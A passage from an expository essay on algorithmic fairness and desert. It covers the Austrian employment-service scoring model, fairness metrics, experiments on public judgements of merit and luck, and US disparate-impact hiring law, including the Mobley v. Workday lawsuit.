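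The scores alone could also justify choosing any of the three. A service might treat a high score as a sign of promise and choose Lukas, or a low one as a sign of hardship and choose Emil. Under the Austrian rule, it would choose Karin. More accurate predictions would not settle whom to choose, because the three rules lead to different choices even from the same correct scores.

The choice between Emil and Karin depends partly on how one understands priority. Kuppler and colleagues assume that a given amount of a resource is equally valuable to everyone, so the course should go to the worst off. If the service instead counts what the course achieves, Karin gains 20 points and Emil six, so he should get the place only if each point for him matters more than three and a third times as much as a point for her. Someone who cares about the worst off could reasonably think it does, but the principle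 of priority doesn't specify how much more his points should count.

The case for favouring the middle group seems to be that people in the high group will manage without help and people in the low group will struggle even with it. That is a claim about benefit, which is a difference between two chances:

benefit = chance of work with the course − chance of work without it

The Austrian score is a single estimate of a person's chance of finding work, so it doesn't measure how much a course would raise that chance. Two people could both score 31 per cent even if the course would add 20 points for one and nothing for the other. The equation gives a weight of −0.21 to having taken a training course in the past, but this doesn't show that training makes people less employable, since advisers may well have sent those who were already struggling. To estimate the benefit, the AMS would have had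 to compare similar people who did and did not take the course.

Each principle also has awkward consequences. The income line is somewhat arbitrary, and a person at €1,401 gets no consideration. Under both need and priority, the service would keep helping someone who wastes every opportunity it gives him. Rewarding past contribution avoids that, but gives the least help to people who have been unable to work. A service that considers only benefit would never help Emil if he always gained a little less than somebody else.

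### Fair predictions and just allocations

Kuppler and colleagues think that research on fair algorithms has neglected this choice. They separate predicting something about people from deciding who gets what. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) calls predictions fair or unfair and allocation rules just or unjust. In its example, a bank that lends to the people most likely to repay has a just rule, but its predictions are unfair if they systematically underestimate how likely women are to repay.

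On this account, the service needs a prediction only when it can't observe what its rule depends on. Lukas's 27 years of work are already on file, so the service can reward them without predicting anything. Rules based on desert will often need no prediction, because under the temporality principle the basis for desert must already exist. For the same reason, the bank's rule is an odd example of justice based on desert, though the article presents it as one.

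Kuppler and colleagues argue that separating the two tasks shows that the usual statistical tests fit only one kind of allocation. Equal true positive rates and equalized odds both require equal prospects for people with the same true label. Equality of opportunity has the same structure, with a qualification in place of the label. This approach makes sense when the label identifies the people who deserve the benefit.

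Equal true positive rates work less well as a standard for need and priority. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have incomes below the threshold for having enough, and the service helps half of each group. The true positive rates are equal, but 100 people still don't have enough, and equality between the sexes doesn't help them. The rates would also be equal if the service had picked the 50 least poor men and the 50 least poor women, whereas priority requires helping the poorest first.

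Kuppler and colleagues argue separately that everyone should run the same risk of a wrong prediction, whatever their sex or education and whether or not they will find work. Emil may be entitled to more support than Lukas, but nothing about either man entitles him to a more accurate assessment, so there is no good reason for inequality here. Equalized odds does not guarantee this equal risk. A model could be wrong about 40 per cent of the people who will stay unemployed and 10 per cent of those who will find work, with the same figures for men and women. It would satisfy equalized odds, yet the people who most need help would be four times as likely to be misjudged.

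This is a good objection to treating equalized odds as sufficient for fairness. Kuppler and colleagues also conclude that passing the existing tests isn't necessary, but that doesn't follow from their own standard. Their standard is a stricter version of equalized odds, because if every person has the same risk of error whatever their label and group, the error rates must match across groups.

Equal risks of error are also a doubtful goal. Achterhold and colleagues point out that the two possible mistakes harm different parties. If the model wrongly predicts that Emil will find work, he loses help he needed, whereas if it wrongly predicts that Lukas will stay unemployed, the AMS pays for a course he did not need. A service that cares about job seekers should accept more of the second mistake to avoid the first. Raising Lukas's risk from 10 to 40 per cent to match Emil's would also make the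 risks equal, but it would help nobody. Kuppler and colleagues themselves report a similar objection to strict equality of resources.

### Counting need as desert

One way to defend the tests is to say that "deserving" covers more than merit. Under Loi and colleagues' fair equality of chances, need can already be the feature that justifies giving someone more. If the true label records who is below the income line, equal true positive rates mean that men and women in need are equally likely to get help, which is worth checking. People also use the word this way in ordinary speech when they say that a sick child deserves treatment, just as the poisoned diners deserved compensation. Kuppler and colleagues stretch the word too when they give support for historically marginalised groups as one application of desert.

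The tests still apply on this reading, but they check only that people with equal claims are treated alike across groups, not that people with stronger claims get more. A service that gave a course to everybody above the income line and nobody below it would satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rate would be zero and its false positive rate 100 per cent for both sexes.

The broad reading also makes a real disagreement hard to state. If Emil had gambled away his savings, many people would say that he needs help but doesn't deserve it, and others would answer that he should get it anyway. If "deserves" already includes "needs", the first group contradicts itself and the second has no coherent claim to answer. Even the broad reading can't easily account for Karin's claim to the course, because that claim rests on the good the course would do her in the future, and good consequences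 are not a desert base.

### Whether the sorting itself is an insult

Elizabeth Anderson rejects sorting citizens into those who deserve help and those who don't. In a 1999 attack on luck egalitarianism, she argued that equality concerns how citizens relate to one another. She objected that a state that judges whether people are to blame for their misfortune abandons the people it blames and demeans the people it helps, who qualify by being pitiable. She imagined a state board that sends out compensation with letters telling recipients which of their defects qualified them for it. In her view, everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal, free from coercion and domination, and inequalities above that level are acceptable.

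The Austrian score was less open to this objection than one might expect. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, it took no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Emil's 10 per cent was discouraging, but it did not measure his character. Advisers were supposed to consider these other factors, and the court that ruled for the AMS in 2025 treated their independent judgement as evidence that the decisions weren't automated. The advisers' involvement made the process lawful, but it also meant that one of them might ask Emil why he hadn't tried harder.

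A defender of desert can answer that holding people responsible is a form of respect. On this view, a service that rewards Lukas for 27 years of work treats him as someone whose choices matter rather than as a case to be managed. Kuppler and colleagues accept this but note that there are other ways to respect people as responsible beings. The defender's argument also gives little help to Emil, who did not choose his impairment.

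Luck egalitarians can reply that their view need not be as harsh as Anderson suggests. Karin chose to stay at home with her child, so on a strict version of the view, her poorer prospects are bad option luck and her own responsibility. Kuppler and colleagues describe a milder version, on which society should compensate people for bad luck that results from socially useful choices, such as caring for a child. Karin's care duties, for which the model marks her down, would then be a reason to help her. But officials would still have to decide which choices were useful enough, and Anderson could fairly object that this is more of the same sorting.

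A better reply is to accept Anderson's minimum for everyone, regardless of blame, and let desert or luck determine what people receive beyond it. Emil then wouldn't have to prove that he deserves help. But the service still couldn't use this principle to choose between him and Karin for the last place, because both are below the minimum.

Anderson's view is hard to turn into a test like the others. Kuppler and colleagues group it with theories of sufficiency, which suggests a condition of this form:

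yᵢ + rᵢ ≥ s for every person i

Here yᵢ is what a person already has, rᵢ is what the state gives them, and s is the amount needed to live as an equal. Applied to hiring, the condition would concern what happens to rejected applicants more than whom a firm selects. Two countries could have identical hiring rates and error rates for men and women, yet in one, rejected applicants could afford to wait for a decent job, while in the other they had to accept whatever terms the next employer offered. Statistical tests of the firms' classifiers would not detect this difference. But money can't represent everything Anderson cares about, since an applicant with a comfortable income can still meet a recruiter who treats her as an inferior.

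## Experiments on what people think is deserved

An employment service that can't decide between Lukas, Karin and Emil could ask the public who has the best claim to the course. Several formal accounts of fairness, including those of Roemer, Loi and colleagues, and Heidari and colleagues, can't be applied without this kind of answer. Researchers have asked thousands of people such questions, often with real money at stake.

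### Splitting a loan between two applicants

For *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena, Huang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend and two people who had each asked for $50,000 to start a business. The applicants differed only in their repayment rates, and each participant saw one of four pairs of rates. Participants then rated the fairness of three decisions on a scale from 1 to 9: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the rates.

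Participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for every pair of rates. They rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55 and 50 per cent or 70 and 40 per cent, but not when the gap was wider. They rated the equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when the rates were 55 and 50 per cent.

All three decisions obey the meritocratic rule that a worse candidate should never get more than a better one, so that rule can't explain the preference. Saxena and colleagues take the result as support for a stricter rule called calibrated fairness, which resembles Singh and colleagues' lottery in tying what candidates get to their chance of being the best. But their proportional split simplifies that rule. As they explain, the original would divide the money according to how often each applicant repays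 when the other does not. If the two repay independently, the two versions give the better applicant these amounts:

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Original rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 | $27,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 | $38,889 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 | $49,390 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 | $50,000 |

In the last row, the original rule gives everything to the better applicant. In a second study, with 1,800 participants, people thought this less fair than the proportional split, so in that case they rejected the rule they are supposed to support. But the proportional split was always between the other two options, so some participants may have preferred it as a compromise.

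In the second study, participants were also told the race of the two male applicants, one black and one white. They again preferred the proportional split overall, but race affected how they compared the other two options. When the repayment rates were far apart, they thought it fairer to give everything to the better applicant than to split the money equally, but only if the better applicant was black. When the rates were 70 and 40 per cent, they preferred an equal split to giving everything to the better applicant, but only if he was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret these results as some support for affirmative action. Participants might instead have thought that a black applicant with a 90 per cent repayment rate had overcome more to achieve it, which would be a judgement about his desert.

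These participants seem to have treated the loan as a prize. By the figures Liu and colleagues used for credit scores, a loan lowers the score of a borrower with a 20 per cent chance of repaying by 105 points on average, so a share of the money may not benefit him. The story also had a human loan officer decide the split, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether people would judge the same split differently if an algorithm had made it.

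### Building a fairness measure from people's answers

Researchers can ask people what they think matters and construct a rule from the answers, instead of asking them to choose between ready-made rules. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) did this with 90 people from Mechanical Turk in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*. They started from the condition Heidari had helped formulate for salaries, which requires that equally deserving people have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. They used the participants' answers to define "deserving", "prospects" and "circumstances".

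The questions concerned defendants whose details came from the COMPAS data. Participants first said whether it was acceptable for each of five features to affect a defendant's treatment. A feature counted as a circumstance if most participants said this was unacceptable. Participants then chose which defendant in each of 25 pairs deserved more leniency, and answered 25 similar questions about which one would benefit more from the algorithm's decision.

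To turn the choices into numbers, Yaghini and colleagues gave each defendant a desert score, d, by adding up a weight for each fact about them. The model assumes that

P(participant says defendant 1 deserves more leniency) = Φ(d₁ − d₂)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as the first defendant's lead grows. The computer finds the weights that make each participant's actual choices most likely. These were the averages:

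| Fact about the defendant | Weight in the desert score |
|---|---|
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Reoffends within two years | −0.41 |
| Number of earlier offences | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Not white | +0.11 |

Equalized odds treats the true label, here reoffending, as the only thing that affects what a defendant deserves. These participants gave about as much weight to the charge, so it does not describe their view. But the weight they gave to reoffending is surprising, because the new crime has not happened when the decision is made. Either the participants rejected the temporality principle, or they took "deserves a more lenient decision" to mean something closer to "is safe to release".

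Participants' answers about race and sex conflict too. Most said that neither should affect a defendant's treatment, yet by the average weights a non-white woman deserves more leniency than a white man with the same record. The difference is 0.30, about two thirds of the effect of a felony charge. Perhaps participants opposed discrimination when asked about race in general but made allowances for disadvantage when comparing two people. A measure built from both sets of answers has the same conflict, because it counts race as a circumstance but also lets it change what a defendant deserves.

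The result also depends on who answers and how their answers are combined. Liberal participants gave race a fairly large weight and conservatives gave it almost none, and 65 per cent of the sample was liberal, about twice the national share. Another way of combining the answers put much more weight on earlier offences. Yaghini and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of the method and say they don't advocate crowdsourcing to settle moral dilemmas.

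### Rewarding effort that circumstances discouraged

Participants in these two studies did not have to judge anyone whose circumstances had affected how hard they tried, the problem that led Roemer to rank people within types. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) used a series of experiments with about 9,000 participants to test how Americans judge such people.

Two workers did a simple task and chose how much to do. A lottery set one worker's pay at 50 cents for each completed task and the other's at 10 cents. Participants, whom economists call spectators because they have no stake in the result, could then divide the workers' total earnings as they thought fair. Some of the spectators' decisions determined what real workers received.

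Suppose Ruth draws a rate of 50 cents per task and completes 60 tasks, earning $30, while Omar draws 10 cents and completes 20, earning $2. In one version of the experiment, workers did not know their rate until they had finished, so the difference in effort would be due to Ruth and Omar, not their rates. In the other version, workers knew their rate from the start, and those on the high rate did about three times as many tasks as those on the low rate, so Omar might also have completed 60 at Ruth's rate. A spectator who wanted to correct for the rate's effect on effort would give Omar more in the second version than in the first.

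On average, spectators made no such correction. Many took money from the better-paid worker to reward the other's effort, but they did so to the same extent in both versions. The sample was large enough for Andre to rule out an increase in the disadvantaged worker's share of more than 0.8 percentage points, or about 26 cents of Ruth and Omar's $32.

The spectators knew that the rates affected effort. When Andre paid them for accurate estimates, they slightly overestimated the effect. Drawing their attention to it just before they divided the money did not change how they divided it. But they responded strongly when Andre told them what their own low-paid worker would have done at the high rate. Without that information, they relied on the number of tasks the worker had completed.

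Andre used the decisions made with this information to estimate how many people held each of four views. The last column shows what each view implies in the example, assuming Omar would have completed 60 tasks at Ruth's rate.

| View | Share of participants | Fair pay for Ruth and Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the effort people actually made | 40% | $24 and $8 |
| Reward the effort they would have made in equal circumstances | 28% | $16 and $16 |
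| Leave the earnings as they are | 16% | $30 and $2 |
| Always pay equally | 15% | $16 and $16 |

So even when spectators knew what Omar would have done, only a minority would have rewarded him for it. A society that followed Roemer's advice and adopted its members' views of responsibility might well reject his method of measuring effort.

A spectator who doesn't know how much Omar would have done at the higher rate can defend ignoring his low rate. Crediting him with 40 extra tasks because other workers did more for 50 cents means judging him by other people's conduct, and Hana objected to being graded that way by England's model. But making no correction is also a guess, because it assumes Omar would have done no more at the higher rate. Since workers on the low rate would on average have done much more, that guess is usually worse than a moderate correction. Andre describes the result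 as a burden of the doubt that falls on the disadvantaged. Myrtle faces the same burden at a university that asks for proof of what she would have scored at a better school.

Further experiments by Andre found that people's views depend partly on whether a fair process produced the unequal circumstances. A lottery between two piece rates is a mild disadvantage, but spectators were no more willing to compensate people in stories about more serious ones. In one story, a black employee does not work hard for a promotion because his employer discriminates and would never promote him anyway. Eighty-one per cent of participants called the circumstances unfair, yet 96 per cent considered the unequal outcome fair. In a story about someone who grew up in poverty and made little effort, 73 per cent called the circumstances unfair and 82 per cent considered the outcome fair.

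### Luck and merit across countries

Americans may be unusually willing to accept inequality. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared 1,000 Americans with 1,000 Norwegians. Each participant acted as a spectator to two workers who had done the same job. One worker had received $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could redistribute the money. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group learned that a lottery had decided, but that the winner would lose $2 for every dollar the other worker gained.

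| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a lottery, with costly redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Split equally when the more productive worker won | 15.3% | 35.6% |

The economists used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that remained after each spectator's decision. For two people, it is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so it is 0 if they get the same and 1 if one of them gets everything. Replacing luck with merit raised the average coefficient by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. The cost of redistribution raised it by only 0.011 and 0.049 respectively, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. People who judge pay by its consequences should have cared more about wasted money than about who worked better, so the result fits the idea that people distinguish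 desert from good consequences.

Meritocrats, who accept inequality due to productivity but not to luck, made up similar shares of the two countries, at 37.5 per cent in the United States and 42.5 per cent in Norway. Libertarians, who accept both kinds of inequality, were more common in the United States (29.4 per cent, against 13.8 per cent in Norway). Egalitarians, who accept neither, were more common in Norway (35.6 per cent, against 15.3 per cent in the United States).

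These shares are less reliable than they look. Each spectator made only one decision, so the experiment could not identify any individual as a meritocrat. The share of meritocrats is the percentage of one group who favoured the more productive worker minus the percentage of another group who favoured the lottery winner. A spectator who simply disliked interfering would count as a libertarian. In a different task, where each participant made several decisions, Andre classified only 16 per cent of Americans as libertarians.

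A later experiment extended the design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the worldwide averages as 0.366 when a lottery decided, 0.417 when redistribution was also costly, and 0.678 when productivity decided. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries disagree mainly about luck. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the study's publication in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

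Meritocrats are most common in the West. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats in a country's population and the logarithm of its national income per head. The correlation doesn't show whether people in rich countries come to believe in merit because their institutions reward it, or build such institutions because they already believe in it. People may also have understood the question differently. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning.

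These experiments also use a narrow idea of merit. Spectators knew which worker had been more productive, but not by how much or whether the difference came from effort or talent. Mulligan and Rawls could both accept the finding that people prefer merit to luck and still disagree about whether anyone deserves to profit from talent.

### From what people accept to what is fair

Spectator experiments show what people accept when they have no stake in the outcome. Fehr and Wu point out in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* that these experiments don't show how much weight people give to fairness when their own money is at risk. Most of them also compare only two people, whereas taxes and wages affect whole populations.

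Even a perfect survey could not establish what is fair. If 96 per cent of people think it fair that an employee passed over because of his race should get nothing, they may be wrong, just as people who approved of slavery were wrong about what slaves deserved. Views also vary with experience and age, though few people would say that what a worker deserves depends on the age of the person judging. Almås and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been unemployed become less willing to respect what others have earned, and that most Norwegian children favour equal pay at about ten and merit from about twelve.

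There is still a good argument that public judgement should constrain a theory of desert. Philosophers test their theories against judgements about cases, such as the belief that poisoned diners deserve compensation. If a few philosophers' reactions to invented cases count as evidence, it is hard to see why the reactions of thousands of other people should not.

Rawls limited this evidence to considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. He proposed adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. This method allows someone to reject a common judgement in favour of a theory, but they should explain why so many people are mistaken.

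The experiments satisfy Rawls's conditions to different degrees. The preference for merit over luck among Americans and Norwegians is fairly good evidence, because the spectators were impartial, knew how the workers had earned the money and decided what real people received. Someone who thinks that merit never justifies unequal pay should be able to explain this preference. The answers about defendants are weaker evidence, since many participants would presumably have revised them if someone had pointed out the conflict over race. The decisions of Andre's spectators are harder to dismiss. These spectators knew that circumstances affected effort and did not change their decisions when reminded, although nobody presented them with Roemer's argument and asked them to reconsider.

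Averaging people's views will not resolve any disagreement that remains after reflection. If Andre's four views were averaged, weighted by how many people hold each, Ruth would receive about $21.50 and Omar about $10.50, but none of the four views implies that they deserve these amounts.

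## American hiring law and two meanings of equal opportunity

The main American law against discrimination in hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability. Lawyers distinguish two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to get rid of the second theory in the name of merit and equal opportunity.

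### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer commits disparate treatment by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a recruiter might reject an applicant named Lakisha because her name suggests that she is Black. The applicant has to prove that the employer acted because of the protected characteristic.

Disparate impact requires no such proof. An employer can be liable when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, unless business necessity justifies the policy, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. The Supreme Court first recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

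Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for every department except the lowest-paid one. In 1960, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of black men. The company could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work, and employees hired without meeting them were doing the same jobs well. The company lost the discrimination case against it, although the courts had not found that it adopted the rules to exclude black workers.

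Under the 1991 amendment, a case can have three steps. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

The ban on disparate treatment resembles formal equality of opportunity but is less strict, because it doesn't require firms to choose the best qualified applicant. A firm that hires its managers' golf partners over better qualified applicants violates formal equality, but it doesn't commit disparate treatment unless race, sex or another protected characteristic influenced the choice.

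Disparate impact looks more like fair equality of opportunity, since segregated schools were a large part of why so few black North Carolinians had diplomas. But the business necessity defence limits the resemblance. If trainee accountants need to be numerate, Omar's bad school gives him no claim against a firm that tests numeracy. If he is poor and white, he may have no claim even against a test that is irrelevant to the job, because Title VII does not protect social class. Disparate impact mostly enforces the part of formal equality that a ban on disparate treatment omits, which is that qualifications must be relevant. It enforces this only where an irrelevant requirement holds back a protected group.

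### The four-fifths comparison

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures together with three other federal bodies. The guidelines include a rule of thumb for spotting a disparity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

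Suppose 200 white and 100 black people apply to a firm that is choosing between two screening tools. Of these applicants, 120 white and 40 black people could do the job well.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, everyone | 116 of 200 (58%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.72 |
| Tool A, qualified only | 108 of 120 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 1.00 |
| Tool B, everyone | 116 of 200 (58%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.86 |
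| Tool B, qualified only | 108 of 120 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 0.67 |

Tool A fails the four-fifths comparison even though capable applicants in both groups have the same chance of getting through. Tool B rejects 16 of the 40 capable black applicants but satisfies the comparison because it lets through 26 black applicants who could not do the job. Comparing success rates among all applicants is a loose form of demographic parity, while comparing them among only qualified applicants is the equal opportunity measure with some tolerance for small gaps.

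The four-fifths comparison ignores qualifications at first so that a court can then examine them. Comparing only qualified applicants would require someone to decide beforehand who is qualified, which was the whole dispute in *Griggs*. If "qualified" had meant "has a diploma and passed the tests", Duke Power could have had a ratio of 1 by treating everyone with those qualifications alike.

This explains Tool A's failure, which only obliges the firm to show that the tool measures something the job requires. The guidelines explain how to do this with a validation study, and the firm should succeed, since Tool A passes 90 per cent of capable applicants and 10 per cent of the rest. Tool B is a harder case for the guidelines because its selection rates would not cause concern, so the firm might never find out how it treats capable black applicants.

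### The merit argument against impact tests

President Trump signed two executive orders that refer to merit in their titles. The first, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Executive Order 14173, January 2025), calls civil-rights protections "a bedrock supporting equality of opportunity for all Americans". It revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practise affirmative action.

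The second, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, April 2025), deals with disparate impact. It states that American principle "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". It argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will engage in "racial balancing" and give up useful tests of skill, which harms applicants and businesses.

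The invented firm could bring Tool A's ratio up to 0.8 by passing five more black applicants or rejecting 11 more white ones. Title VII forbids it from setting different cut-offs by race, but no equally clear rule stops it from quietly replacing Tool A with Tool B. A validation study costs money and might not convince a judge, so a cautious firm could decide that Tool B is safer, even though it is the worse tool.

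New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a 2003 promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid someone to record the study materials on tape and had studied for eight to 13 hours a day. He had prepared for the exam that the city set, so he had a strong complaint when it ignored the results. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for him and his colleagues, holding that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The commentary *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* notes that the court did not decide whether the city had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

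So employers do face pressure to select by group, but the 2025 order exaggerates it. The order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever there are "any differences in outcomes in certain circumstances", and never mentions the business necessity defence. *Trump’s Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, says the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law. The order's practical claim could still be right if the defence is so expensive that employers rarely risk relying on it. Showing this would take evidence about how many good tests employers have abandoned, and the order gives none.

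The order's definition of equal opportunity is also incomplete by its own meritocratic standard. Duke Power applied its diploma rule to everyone, but the rule still kept capable people out of jobs. A meritocrat has as much reason to object to that as to Ricci's treatment. The order directs officials to issue guidance, which employers are free to ignore, on giving people access to jobs whether or not they have a college education. This suggests that its drafters see the problem with irrelevant credentials.

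Firms that set irrelevant requirements will miss good workers, so competition must discourage such requirements to some extent. But a firm never sees the work of the people it turns away, so it may take decades to notice what it is losing.

Software strengthens the argument for impact tests. A classifier trained on past recruiters' choices can exclude black applicants even if no one at the firm intends it to, and a law concerned only with intentions would hardly apply.

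### What federal agencies have done

Executive Order 14281 could not repeal Title VII, but it directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the department, employers may use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores despite unequal results, so long as the practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose". Applicants must prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage under which unequal results would matter only as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination".

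"Useful" is a much easier standard to meet than "necessary". A neutral rule against long absences might well meet it, even though the rule would count against applicants who may take parental leave. The National Law Review reports that the opinion also puts the burden on applicants to prove that a practice is unreasonable. Employers hold most of the evidence about whether a test predicts good work.

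The EEOC has since moved to cut back its guidance and data collection. On 30 June it rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In July it proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers record the make-up of their workforces (EEOC, 2026). In October it voted to drop its 2012 advice on screening applicants with a criminal history, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

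The EEOC may rescind the 1978 guidelines next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office has already removed them from its hiring regulations, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

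None of this changes Title VII or the Supreme Court's precedents. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves unless the courts rule otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers' uncertainty about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If they stop, a rejected applicant may sue them for bias they failed to find, but if they continue and adjust their methods, they may face a complaint that they considered race.

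Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for inspection. Black and colleagues contrast lending, where examiners routinely visit banks whether or not anyone has complained, with employment, where the EEOC almost always waits for a complaint. A job seeker who receives a two-line rejection rarely has grounds to file one.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), the news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230, drawing on Reuters, reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé named Morehouse College, a historically black men's college. He and the other plaintiffs say that Workday trains its tools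 on employers' existing workforces, causing them to repeat old biases. Workday denies this, saying that the tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

The dispute concerns three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes based on the company's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to consider. Employers choose whether to turn them on.

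Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue it. The judge held that he could, because employers had plausibly given Workday the task of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their "agent" (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). Before its change of policy, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting him (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue, which would not have been possible under a law limited to disparate treatment.

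Four others over 40 joined Mobley, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs and almost never got an interview. In May 2025, the federal court for Northern California provisionally allowed more people to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). Workday objected that these people had different qualifications. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge found this did not matter at that stage because the plaintiffs had alleged one common policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

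In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed because Workday is headquartered there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments, shows that she had also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. In July she refused to let the company appeal early a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, and on 10 November Workday asked her to deny that request and break up the existing age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

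The plaintiffs need to show that the software caused a disparity, and a hundred rejections don't establish that. Someone with a 1 per cent chance at each job would have a 37 per cent chance of losing all 100. Qualifications matter to this question, even if they did not matter for joining the case. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a shortage of qualified non-white applicants does not amount to disparate impact if it is not the employer's fault.

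Workday argues that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But applicants could describe the same outcomes even if the feature hurt older applicants. Suppose that, without the feature, 10 per cent of qualified applicants under 40 and 9 per cent of older ones get an interview, while with it the figures are 10 and 6 per cent. The feature would have reduced older applicants' interviews by a third, yet at least nine in ten applicants in every group would still report rejection or silence.

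To find such a gap, the plaintiffs would need interview rates by age for similar employers with and without the feature. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from the company do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs would also need a definition of "qualified" that doesn't come from Workday's own match scores. If they used those scores, applicants whom the software wrongly scored low would drop out of the comparison, which would repeat the mistake of counting only people with diplomas at Duke Power.

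Even a proven gap would not show that Mobley or anyone else deserved a particular job.

### City and state rules

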